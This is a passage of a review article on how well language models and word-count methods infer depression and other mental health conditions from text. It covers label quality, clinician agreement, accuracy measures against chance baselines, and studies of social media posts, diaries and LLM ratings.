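# Inferring mental health status from text: how far language models beat chance, and why assessment relies on language

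## What is being inferred, and what counts as better than chance

Inferring mental health status from text means using what a person has said or written to estimate whether they have a condition such as depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or psychosis, or how severe it is. The text can be an interview transcript, answers to open questions, chat messages, a diary or social media posts. Early studies mostly counted words. More recent ones often use language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers test the estimate by comparing it with a reference label, which is an independent measure of the same person, usually a questionnaire score or a clinician's diagnosis.

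Much of this work concerns depression. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gathered 123 publications that tested machine-learning methods for detecting depression from adults' own words. Across the 43 studies they could pool for accuracy, the methods correctly classified 80% of people. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what "depressed" meant in each study, how many people in the sample were depressed, and how accurate a method that ignored the text would have been.

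### What the reference label records

The easiest label to collect is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves, most often the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire). Respondents rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the item on suicidal thoughts and stops at 24. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) found that 51 of 105 speech studies took their labels from the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8. More than half the results that Fisher and colleagues collected come from one family of interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Its public parts, DAIC-WOZ (189 interviews by a virtual interviewer) and the extended E-DAIC (275 interviews), use PHQ-8 scores as labels.

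A questionnaire score depends on what someone is willing to report. Maran and colleagues point out that people can mask their symptoms, intentionally or not. The score also doesn't show why a symptom is present, so poor sleep and tiredness add the same points for a depressed person, a new parent and someone with heart failure.

Most studies then turn the total into a yes or no, usually with a cut-off of 10. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* draws on 100 studies in which 44,503 people had both a PHQ-9 score and a diagnostic assessment. The roughly 10% with major depression averaged 13 points and everyone else averaged 4, but scores varied widely, and at least a quarter of the people with major depression scored 9 or less. The cut-off does better when compared only with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer can ask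 follow-up questions. In that comparison, *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that a cut-off of 10 correctly flags 85% of people with depression and correctly clears 85% of the others.

Even with those rates, most people labelled "depressed" are not depressed in a population where one person in ten is. Of 1,000 people, 100 are depressed, and 85 of them score 10 or more. Of the other 900, 135 also score 10 or more. So 220 people are labelled "depressed", but only 39% of them are, by the interview's standard.

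The cut-off of 10 is also less certain than it seems. The cut-off that worked best within each of the 100 studies ranged from 3 to 18, probably in large part because the studies were small (the median study had 28 people with depression). *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* shows a similar problem with a questionnaire for the period around childbirth. A cut-off of 10 flagged 22.2% of participants, while 9.0% had major depression according to interviews. A cut-off of 14 matched the interviews on average, but its estimates for individual studies were off by as much as 18 percentage points.

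A diagnosis comes from an interview, and interviews differ in how much freedom they give the interviewer. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe the semi-structured type as a guided diagnostic conversation in which the interviewer asks standard questions, may add others, and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. The usual example is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM disorders (SCID), which follows the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer, who need not be a clinician, reads a script word for word. The script probably makes the result more repeatable but possibly less valid. Both types take time and trained staff, and depend on what the patient is willing to tell a stranger.

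Questionnaires and interviews also pick out different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compares the PHQ-9, scored by a symptom rule rather than by its total, with a fully structured interview in 4,483 German adults. The prevalence of current depression was 2.7% by questionnaire and 3.9% by interview. Only 54.5% of the questionnaire's cases were also cases in the interview, and only 37.9% of the interview's cases were also cases on the questionnaire. A language model that reproduced the questionnaire labels perfectly would therefore disagree with the interview about nearly half the people it flagged.

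Some social media datasets have no independent label. Annotators read the posts and decide whether the writer seems depressed, and the model then predicts their judgment from the same posts. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on social media, partly because this procedure uses the same text to define depression and to predict it.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

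No laboratory test can diagnose depression, so a diagnosis depends on how a clinician interprets an interview. In 1971 the psychiatrist R. E. Kendell described an experiment in which large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles diagnosed the same eight patients, three American and five English, from videotaped interviews. The two groups disagreed badly about some patients, and because they had watched the same tapes, the patients could not be the source of the difference. The Americans had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included patients the British would have diagnosed with depression, mania, neurotic illness or personality disorder.

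Psychiatry responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews, as Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, recounts. Researchers usually measure the result with kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, each of whom chose a diagnosis from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors would have matched 13.1% of the time by chance. The agreement score was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on the same scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors therefore matched in about 0.131 + 0.48 × 0.869, or 55%, of comparisons. Years of experience made no significant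 difference.

Agreement on major depression was considerably lower in the field trials for the DSM-5, the manual's fifth edition. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) covers eleven academic centres where two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing the patient's earlier diagnoses. For major depression in adults, kappa was 0.28 across four sites (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), with individual sites ranging from 0.13 to 0.42. Kappa was 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder and 0.67 for PTSD.

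If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means they agree about 70% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. When one of them diagnoses depression, the other does too about half the time.

The criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the figure. The trial's researchers attribute it to most patients having several conditions at once. One clinician might record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while a colleague might decide that PTSD accounted for all the symptoms, so they would agree only on PTSD. Earlier trials had often excluded such patients. The results from Boberg and colleagues fit this explanation reasonably well. In their study, 88% of doctors chose the intended diagnosis for the written case of depression, which was built to meet the criteria and gave every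 doctor the same information.

Standards for good agreement have also fallen. Boberg and colleagues note that in the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss, who helped develop the use of kappa in psychiatry, considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. In the DSM-5 trials, values from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

Structured interviews are more reliable than ordinary practice, though their reliability varies. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas for the SCID of 0.61 to 0.81 between raters and 0.56 to 0.78 when interviewers repeat the interview. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took a standardized interview twice, about nine days apart, and kappa ranged from 0.30 for social anxiety disorder to 0.90 for PTSD. A study with SCID labels therefore tests its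 model against more reliable labels than a study with routine clinic diagnoses. Unreliability in any label limits how strongly a model's predictions can correlate with it.

### From text to a judgement

The simplest method counts how often each word occurs, or how many words fall into a category of a psychological dictionary, such as sadness. A statistical model then sets a weight for each count, using data from people whose labels are known. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the method ignores context, so "not sad" may count as one sad word.

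A classifier on embeddings starts from richer input. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces for a word or passage, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The network stays fixed and only a small classifier learns from the labelled people, so the method suits small samples. However, it is much harder to say what any one number stands for.

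Researchers fine-tune a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, by continuing its training on labelled transcripts. This adjusts the network itself until its output matches the labels. With only a few hundred people, the model can learn quirks of the sample, so researchers have to test it on people who were not in the training data.

A zero-shot prompt needs no labelled examples. The researcher gives a large language model the transcript and an instruction, such as to rate each PHQ-8 symptom from 0 to 3, and adds up the ratings. The researcher still has to choose the wording, whether the model answers in digits or letters, whether it reads the whole conversation or only the patient's side, and how its answers become a score. Lin treats each combination of these choices as a separate rater. Fisher and colleagues did not require a held-out test for such studies, because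 the model is not fitted to the sample. That seems fair for one prompt fixed in advance, but less so if researchers try twenty prompts and publish the best.

The newer methods were not clearly more accurate in the studies that Fisher and colleagues pooled. Dictionary-based features averaged 86% accuracy (5 studies), features from transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, 81% (18 studies), and simple word counts 75% (7 studies). When the reviewers tested these study characteristics one at a time, only the source of the text reliably accounted for differences in accuracy, which was highest for structured clinical interviews.

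### The measures, worked from one table

In an invented example, a clinic has 100 patients, and 20 of them have depression according to the reference label. The base rate, the share of people in the sample who have the condition, is therefore 20%. A model reads something each patient has written and flags 30 patients as having depression.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
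| Flagged | 14 (true positives, TP) | 16 (false positives, FP) | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 64 (true negatives, TN) | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The next table gives the usual measures for this model and for two methods that ignore the text: answering "no" for every patient and tossing a coin for each. The coin-toss figures are expected averages.

| Measure | Formula | The model | Always "no" | Coin toss |
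|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 64/80 = 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 78/100 = 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 14/30 = 0.47 | undefined | 0.20 |
| F1, depressed | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 28/50 = 0.56 | 0 | 0.29 |
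| F1, not depressed | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 128/150 = 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.44 | 0 by convention | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of the others whom it does not flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two groups with equal weight, whatever their size. The chance level of macro-F1 depends on the base rate and is about 0.45 here.

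The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a fraction. The numerator is 14 × 64 − 16 × 6 = 800, and the denominator is the square root of 30 × 20 × 80 × 70, or about 1,833, which gives an MCC of 0.44. This equals the ordinary correlation between flags and labels when each is coded as 1 or 0. When a model gives a score and the label is also a score, such as a PHQ-8 total, researchers correlate the two directly. A correlation of 1 means that one score is an exact straight-line function of the other, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation.

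The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, with ties counting half. The invented clinic has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. In 14 × 64 = 896 of them, only the depressed patient has a flag. In 608, both or neither have one, so the pair is tied. In the remaining 96, only the patient without depression has a flag. The AUC is therefore (896 + 304) / 1,600 = 0.75, which equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does when the only scores are yes and no. A graded score breaks the ties, so the AUC uses more of the information in the model's output.

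The AUC and the correlation do not measure calibration, which is whether scores are at the right level. Adding six points to everyone's predicted PHQ-8 total would leave both unchanged, but many more people would cross the cut-off of 10. Lin reports that two open language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, yet one would flag 24 of every 100 people and the other 80.

### Three meanings of "better than chance"

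The weakest claim is that the model beats a coin toss. In the invented clinic it does, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against 0.50. If flags and labels were unrelated, a table at least this lopsided would turn up less than once in 10,000 times. This significance test is strong evidence that the model beats chance, but it gives very little information about the size of the advantage, because with enough people almost any association is statistically significant. A correlation of 0.05 in a sample of 10,000 has a p-value below one in a million, yet it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation between people.

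It is harder to show that the model beats always giving the more common answer. The invented model fails this test on accuracy, at 78% against 80%, even though its p-value is tiny. The PHQ-9 can also barely beat this baseline. In *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression*, a cut-off of 10 was right about 90.2% of South African chronic care patients and caught 41.6% of those with depression, while answering "no" for everyone would have been right about 88.6%. But accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which clinics do not. Compared with answering "no" for everyone, the invented model finds 14 depressed patients but raises 16 false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a depressed patient is more than about 14% worse than a false alarm. Balanced accuracy, MCC and macro-F1 are used largely to keep a blanket answer from scoring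 well.

How hard it is to beat always giving the more common answer depends on how many people in the sample are depressed. Maran and colleagues found that on average 45.9% of participants in speech studies were depressed, compared with an estimated 3.8% of the world's population. If the invented model has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 in both groups, it is 75% accurate in the typical study sample, where always answering "no" is 54% accurate. In the general population it is 80% accurate, but always answering "no" is 96% accurate. About three-quarters of the people it flags in the study sample are depressed, compared with about one in eight in the general population. In practice sensitivity and specificity tend to shift as well, because volunteers with clear-cut depression are easier to tell from healthy ones than depressed patients in a waiting room are from other patients.

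A clinic needs to know whether the model adds anything to its referral letters, histories and, very often, PHQ-9 scores. Suppose the invented clinic uses a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. It flags 17 of the 20 depressed patients and 12 of the 80 others, which already beats the model. Suppose also that the model flags 81% of the patients whom the questionnaire flagged and 9% of the rest, whether or not they are depressed. It then flags 0.81 × 17 + 0.09 × 3, or about 14, of the depressed patients and 0.81 × 12 + 0.09 × 68, or about 16, of the others. These numbers match the table. The same table, with the same p-value, could therefore come from a model that adds nothing once the clinic has seen the questionnaire results or from one that catches the patients whom the questionnaire misses, and the clinic couldn't tell which from the table.

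Comparisons with clinicians can mislead in a similar way. The invented model's kappa with its label is 0.42, higher than the 0.28 between clinicians for major depression in the DSM-5 trials, but this doesn't show that the model outperforms psychiatrists. The patients and base rates differ, and the model's agreement was measured against a questionnaire rather than another clinician.

To test whether text adds value, researchers have to predict the label from what the clinic already has, predict it again with the text included, and compare the two predictions on new patients. A significance test is also useful here if it tests the difference between the two. When the label is a PHQ-8 score, even a perfect model could only replace a form that takes a few minutes to fill in, though that may be useful where nobody hands out the form.

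## Posts, messages and diaries: the signal in everyday writing

A text-based estimate is most useful where nobody hands out a questionnaire, and people write a great deal in such places, in posts, messages to friends and diaries. Nobody has asked them about their symptoms, so any sign of depression has to show in how they write about other things.

### Counting words

Psychologists started by counting words. Depressed people tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people, and to use more words for negative emotions. The usual explanation for the pronouns is that depression turns a person's attention inward. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) lists such findings about word use from interviews, journals and social media. Other researchers have counted absolutist words such as "always"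 and "completely".

These associations are modest and do not appear in every kind of text. *Fabla*, a comparison of spoken and typed diaries, reports that depression correlated at 0.31 with first-person pronouns and at 0.29 with negative emotion words among 73 people who spoke their entries. Neither correlation was significant in the typed diaries, and neither spoken one remained significant after correction for the 36 comparisons the researchers made. In *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents*, a study of 40 teenagers, those with more depressive symptoms did type more negative emotion words into their phones. The subject also seems to matter, since *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that symptoms were associated with word use in people's stories about negative events but not positive ones.

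Researchers then linked Facebook posts to medical records. In a study of 683 people, summarized in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, the posts predicted a recorded diagnosis of depression with an AUC of 0.72. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* extends the approach to 21 groups of conditions, using about 20 million words from 999 consenting patients. Language improved on demographic information for 18 of the 21 and did particularly well for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychosis. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness*, Facebook activity distinguished patients with schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalization.

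A strength of these studies is that the label comes from outside the text. The label is still imperfect, because the comparison group probably includes some depressed people who never saw a doctor about their depression and so have no diagnosis on record.

### When the posts decide who is depressed

Linking posts to medical records requires patients' consent and a hospital's cooperation, and most researchers use labels that are easier to get. He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, reviewed 136 journal articles published since 2021. Of these, 104 took their labels from the platform itself, using keywords, hashtags, membership of topic communities or users' descriptions of themselves. Only seven used questionnaires, and six used clinical or service records.

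Researchers often collect users who have written something like "I was diagnosed with depression", label them depressed, and train a classifier to tell their posts from those of a comparison group. The classifier can succeed just by detecting who talks about depression. Someone who writes about antidepressants, therapy and mental health campaigns is easy to pick out, whatever their current state of mind. Deleting the diagnosis statement doesn't help much, because the same person's other posts are full of related words.

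The labels are also wrong in both directions. People who have recovered may count as depressed, and depressed people who never mention it count as healthy. The second error is more serious for screening. Kelley and colleagues point out that a person who announces a diagnosis on Twitter is not hiding it, and so is probably not one of the undiagnosed people such a tool would be meant to find.

Labelling people as depressed because of keywords in their tweets can inflate a model's results. Kelley and colleagues had tweets and questionnaire scores from the same people, so they could test this directly. When "depressed" meant having used depression-related keywords, the model reached an AUC of 0.83 and classified 84% of users correctly. When it meant scoring above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire, the AUC was 0.57 and accuracy was 57%. Only half of the people who had used the keywords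 met the questionnaire's cut-off. This is one sample from one platform, but the gap is large enough to make a nearly useless classifier look impressive.

Reviews of this research have the same problem. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.63 between social media text and depression. Twenty of those studies relied on users' own statements about a diagnosis or did not explain how they established depression. Where a study had tested several algorithms, the review used the best one.

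Circular labels can't explain every high figure, though. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, accepted only PHQ-9 scores or clinicians' diagnoses as labels and still got a pooled correlation of 0.605, from 15 models in 11 studies. But the studies cover more than everyday writing, including clinical interviews, where people are asked about their symptoms. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the best model for each dataset and dropped older papers with few citations, and both choices probably raised the pooled correlation.

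Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2020, when Chancellor and De Choudhury found in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* that many papers did not clearly define the condition they were predicting. The 104 articles that He and colleagues counted all came out after that.

### A year of tweets and a correlation of 0.16

For the Twitter study, Kelley and colleagues recruited 1,006 users, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, who completed nine mental health questionnaires and shared their past year of Twitter activity. The researchers measured the text with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the standard psychological dictionary. They then trained a statistical model to predict the depression score and tested it on the 30% of participants they had held out of training.

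Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.16, so the model accounts for about 2.5% (0.16 squared) of the variation between people.

This is very little information about any one person. Suppose the questionnaire's scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, as PHQ-9 scores do in many general samples. If someone's tweets put them one standard deviation above average on the model's score, the best guess for their depression score rises by 0.8 points. The typical error of that guess is 4.9 points, compared with 5 points without the tweets. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher predicted score is the more depressed about 55% of the time.

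A model that used only age and gender did slightly better than one that used tweets, and adding the tweets to age and gender raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.22. Facebook posts seem to be somewhat more informative. In *Head versus heart*, language predicted depression with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for age and gender and 0.32 for the two together. But the average error fell only from 4.63 points to 4.52, so even these posts would hardly change what a clinician believed about any one person.

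The Twitter figure may understate what is possible. Kelley and colleagues used only dictionary categories, and a more capable model might extract more. The result also improved with more text, although the model still explained only 4.3% of the variation among the quarter of users who tweeted most. Small effects are also normal in psychiatry. Kelley and colleagues note that childhood adversity, a recognised risk factor, predicts mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. This comparison supports studying tweets to learn about depression in large groups, but not using them to screen individuals.

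### Depression or distress in general

A weak score might still be useful if it pointed to depression specifically. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, meaning that a score tracks the condition it is named after and not distress in general. A score that rose with any kind of distress would still correlate with depression, but it would be a poor measure of it.

Kelley and colleagues tested for this by taking the model they had trained on depression and comparing its output with the other eight questionnaires.

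| Questionnaire | Correlation with the depression model's score |
|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety | 0.21 |
| Schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions, in mild form) | 0.19 |
| Depression | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety | 0.16 |
| Eating disorders | 0.12 |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 0.12 |
| Apathy | 0.11 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.04 |

The model did no better than chance on impulsivity, the eighth measure. The "depression" score measured anxiety at least as well as it measured depression, though the differences at the top of the table are small.

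It is debatable how much of this is due to the model. The questionnaires all correlate with one another, and Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with major depression is 8.2 times as likely as someone without it to have generalized anxiety disorder. If two conditions mostly occur in the same people, no method can easily separate them, and some psychiatrists see the overlap as a reason to redraw the categories. Clinicians had the same difficulty in the DSM-5 field trials.

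To remove the overlap, Kelley and colleagues then reduced the questionnaires to three broader dimensions and looked for words associated with each one when the other two were held constant. Anger words were associated with the dimension that combined anxiety and depression, while "I" and "me" were associated mainly with compulsivity and intrusive thoughts. Frequent use of "I", the best-known marker of depression in the field, may therefore not be a sign of depression itself.

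A score that measures general distress is enough for a university that wants to offer a conversation to any student who is struggling, but a clinic choosing between treatments for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder needs one that can distinguish the two.

### Facebook posts by Black and White Americans

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited American Facebook users who filled in the PHQ-9 and agreed to share their posts. They matched Black and White participants on age and gender, which left 868 people, half from each group. Higher PHQ-9 scores were associated with more use of "I" among White participants but not among Black participants.

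The same was true of some topics people wrote about. Rai and colleagues identified 23 clusters of negative words that were associated with depression across the whole sample. Five of them, covering themes such as worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression only among White participants.

Rai and colleagues then trained models on similar amounts of text from each group and tested each model on both groups. One set of models used words, phrases, dictionary categories and topics, and the other used BERT embeddings. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

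| Trained on posts by | Features | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | Words and topics | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | Words and topics | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White participants | BERT | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black participants | BERT | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With 434 people in each group, the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training a model on Black participants' posts did not improve its performance for them, and that model worked better on White participants, so the problem is not simply that models learn from White people's writing. Sunny Rai, the lead author, told Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that the team had repeated the analysis many times because "we thought we were doing something wrong".

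Black participants' rates of using "I" varied about as much as White participants' rates, so a lack of variation does not explain why the word was not linked to depression among Black participants. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show up in the language of Black people, or that it shows up in features they did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speech rate. Rai also told Penn Today that the model may need more data from Black participants, or that people may keep signs of depression off social media because of stigma.

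The idea that depression leaves no trace in Black people's language is by far the boldest of these, and De Freitas (2024) objects to it in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* He argues that Facebook is public and that people who face racism have additional reasons to show signs of mental illness only in private. He adds that posts give a model little context, that BERT learned from far less text than current models, and that Black Americans differ considerably from one another.

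The objection about the setting seems the strongest, because it explains why the Black-trained model failed as well. If people leave depression out of their public posts, no model can learn to detect it from them. The objection about BERT is harder to judge. BERT did worse than simple word features in every cell of the table, so a better language model might recover some signal, but nobody can tell from these data. The study does show that a tool validated on White users could fail for Black users without anyone noticing, since the average over both groups would still look respectable.

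### Nine neutral questions and a three-week forecast

If public posts are too guarded, researchers can ask for private writing, such as text messages, conversations with a mental health chatbot, or short answers to open questions. For *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024), Hur, Heffner and colleagues at Yale University asked 467 people, nearly all living in the United Kingdom, nine open questions about the past two weeks. Answering them took less than ten minutes on average.

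Hur and colleagues reworded the nine PHQ-9 items as neutral questions on the same subjects, so "trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much" became a question about sleep patterns. Participants were therefore describing their symptoms, or the lack of them, in their own words. The correlation of about −0.6 between the emotional tone of their answers and their current PHQ-9 scores is thus not very surprising.

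Everyone completed the PHQ-9 again three weeks later, and Hur and colleagues tested whether the tone of the writing predicted the later score among people who had started with the same score. A group of 470 volunteers rated how positive and how negative each answer was from 0 to 10, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did the same from a similar instruction. LIWC counted positive and negative words.

ChatGPT's ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of the human raters, and both predicted change. People who wrote more negatively tended to get worse. The LIWC counts correlated at more than 0.7 with the human ratings, but neither they nor a measure built from pronouns and verb tenses predicted change. The result held for both the 179 people who wrote on the same day as their first PHQ-9 and the 288 who wrote a day later. It also held after the researchers accounted for participants' current mood, estimated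 from happiness ratings during a gambling task.

The word counts may have failed because they ignore context, though Hur and colleagues don't isolate what the raters and ChatGPT picked up.

The human ratings added little to the prediction. Someone's current PHQ-9 score already predicts the score three weeks later very well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.84 in the two groups. The ratings reduced what was left unexplained by about 5% in the same-day group and about 2% in the next-day group. Hur and colleagues also tested the full model, which included the first PHQ-9 score and demographics, on people it had not been fitted to. In the same-day group its typical error was 3.05 points, compared with about 3.4 from assuming that everyone changed by the average amount. In the next-day group the figures were 3.23 and 3.25, practically no improvement.

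In two samples, people's language gave some indication of where their symptoms were heading, but not enough for a clinician to forecast much for a particular patient. The participants also had mostly mild symptoms, with average PHQ-9 scores of about 6, and Hur and colleagues leave open whether the method works in people with diagnosed or severe depression.

### One minute a day on video

Diaries are closer to text produced without prompting about symptoms. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, 108 volunteers, 45% of them in outpatient treatment, recorded a short video every day for two to three weeks. They were asked to spend about a minute describing the day's most significant event: what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The researchers transcribed the recordings, and language models rated how depressed the speaker seemed.

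Across participants, the model's average rating of each person's diaries correlated at 0.61 with their own daily reports of depression and at 0.53 with the severity of major depression in a clinical interview. On days when people reported feeling more depressed than usual, the model's rating of that day's video also tended to be higher, with a within-person correlation of 0.45, so the ratings reflected more than stable differences in personality.

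The ratings also predicted the interviewers' ratings even after the researchers accounted for participants' self-reports, which is the comparison a clinic needs. The standardized coefficient was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.58, so the estimate is imprecise but above zero.

The difference between the diary study's 0.61 and the 0.16 from Twitter can't be credited to the language model, because too many other things differ between the studies. The diarists were asked to talk privately about their feelings, and did so in the same weeks that they rated their mood, whereas the tweets came from the year before the questionnaire. The diary study also recruited people with a wide range of mental health problems, and a correlation tends to be higher when people differ more. Its participants also filled in a long symptom survey every evening, which may have influenced what they talked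 about.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, tested discriminant validity in the same 108 people. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated every transcript on five broad areas of psychopathology, and the researchers averaged the results. The areas were negative affectivity (which covers anxiety and low mood), detachment, antagonism, disinhibition and anankastia (a rigid need for control). The transcripts averaged 120 words, and a typical participant supplied about 1,800 words in total.

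Each rating correlated most strongly with the participant's own report of the same area, at 0.42 on average and 0.61 for negative affectivity. Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the models pick up cues specific to each area, not just general distress. They add that 0.42 is about the level of agreement between people's descriptions of themselves and those given by friends, relatives and clinicians.

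The results were less clear when the models' ratings were compared with clinical interviews. The negative affectivity rating correlated at 0.54 with its counterpart in the interview. But the disinhibition rating correlated at 0.32 with interview-rated disinhibition and at 0.50 with interview-rated negative affectivity. The antagonism rating was nearly unrelated to its counterpart and correlated at 0.36 with negative affectivity. At least when judged against interviews, then, several of the ratings seem to measure distress rather than the traits they are named for. Ringwald and colleagues reasonably point out that participants' own reports of antagonism and anankastia also failed to match the interviews, so the problem is not unique to the language models.

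They suggest that people don't volunteer their more hostile or impulsive behaviour when talking about their day, but will admit to it on a questionnaire. That would limit what even the most capable model could find in an open-ended diary. Distress is easier to detect, which may be why models identify depression and anxiety best.

All 108 participants were English-speaking research volunteers aged 18 to 40, and none was in treatment for a psychotic disorder. The Facebook models were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others, but Ringwald and colleagues could not test whether the same was true of their ratings.

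## Answers to symptom questions compared with a life story

Many of the field's highest figures come from studies in which researchers asked people about their symptoms and gave a language model the answers. People writing tweets or diaries may not mention depression.

### Early results with Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023) tested Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model with extra training on medical text. They gave it transcripts from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, asked whether it was familiar with the PHQ-8, and then asked what score it would estimate for the participant. They gave it no labelled examples and showed it only the participant's side of each conversation, so it couldn't pick up hints from the interviewer's questions.

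On 145 depression assessments, Med-PaLM 2 judged which side of the cut-off of 10 people fell on with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.84. Its estimates averaged 8.5 points and the PHQ-8 scores averaged 7.9, a difference that was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.23). Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that the model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of human clinical raters.

I think that claims too much.

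The t-test compares two averages, so a model that gave the same 145 estimates to the wrong people would also have passed it. The correlation between individuals' estimates and their PHQ-8 scores was 0.55. The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire, so the "human raters" were the participants themselves, and the comparison included no clinician's judgement.

It is unclear how much better the model did than always answering "no". Galatzer-Levy and colleagues count 69 of the 145 people as depressed, so always answering "no" would be 52% accurate. But the sensitivity (0.75), specificity (0.82) and precision (0.65) they report are consistent with each other only if about 31% were depressed, and then always answering "no" would be 69% accurate. The model beats both figures, but the second by a much smaller margin.

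Med-PaLM 2 did less well on trauma. Among 115 people with scores on a PTSD checklist, it flagged only 30% of those above the cut-off, with a specificity of 0.98, and its estimates correlated with checklist scores at 0.41. The researchers also gave it 40 written cases from a published companion to the DSM-5. It named the right diagnosis in 31, but it found the additional diagnoses or qualifiers in only 5 of the 24 cases that had any.

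Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, obtained a closer match by using text that was entirely about depression. They used short essays by 955 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited so that about half had reported a diagnosis of major depression or generalized anxiety. The researchers asked the writers whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks and requested at least a paragraph on whatever mattered most to them. The writers then filled in the PHQ-9 in the same sitting.

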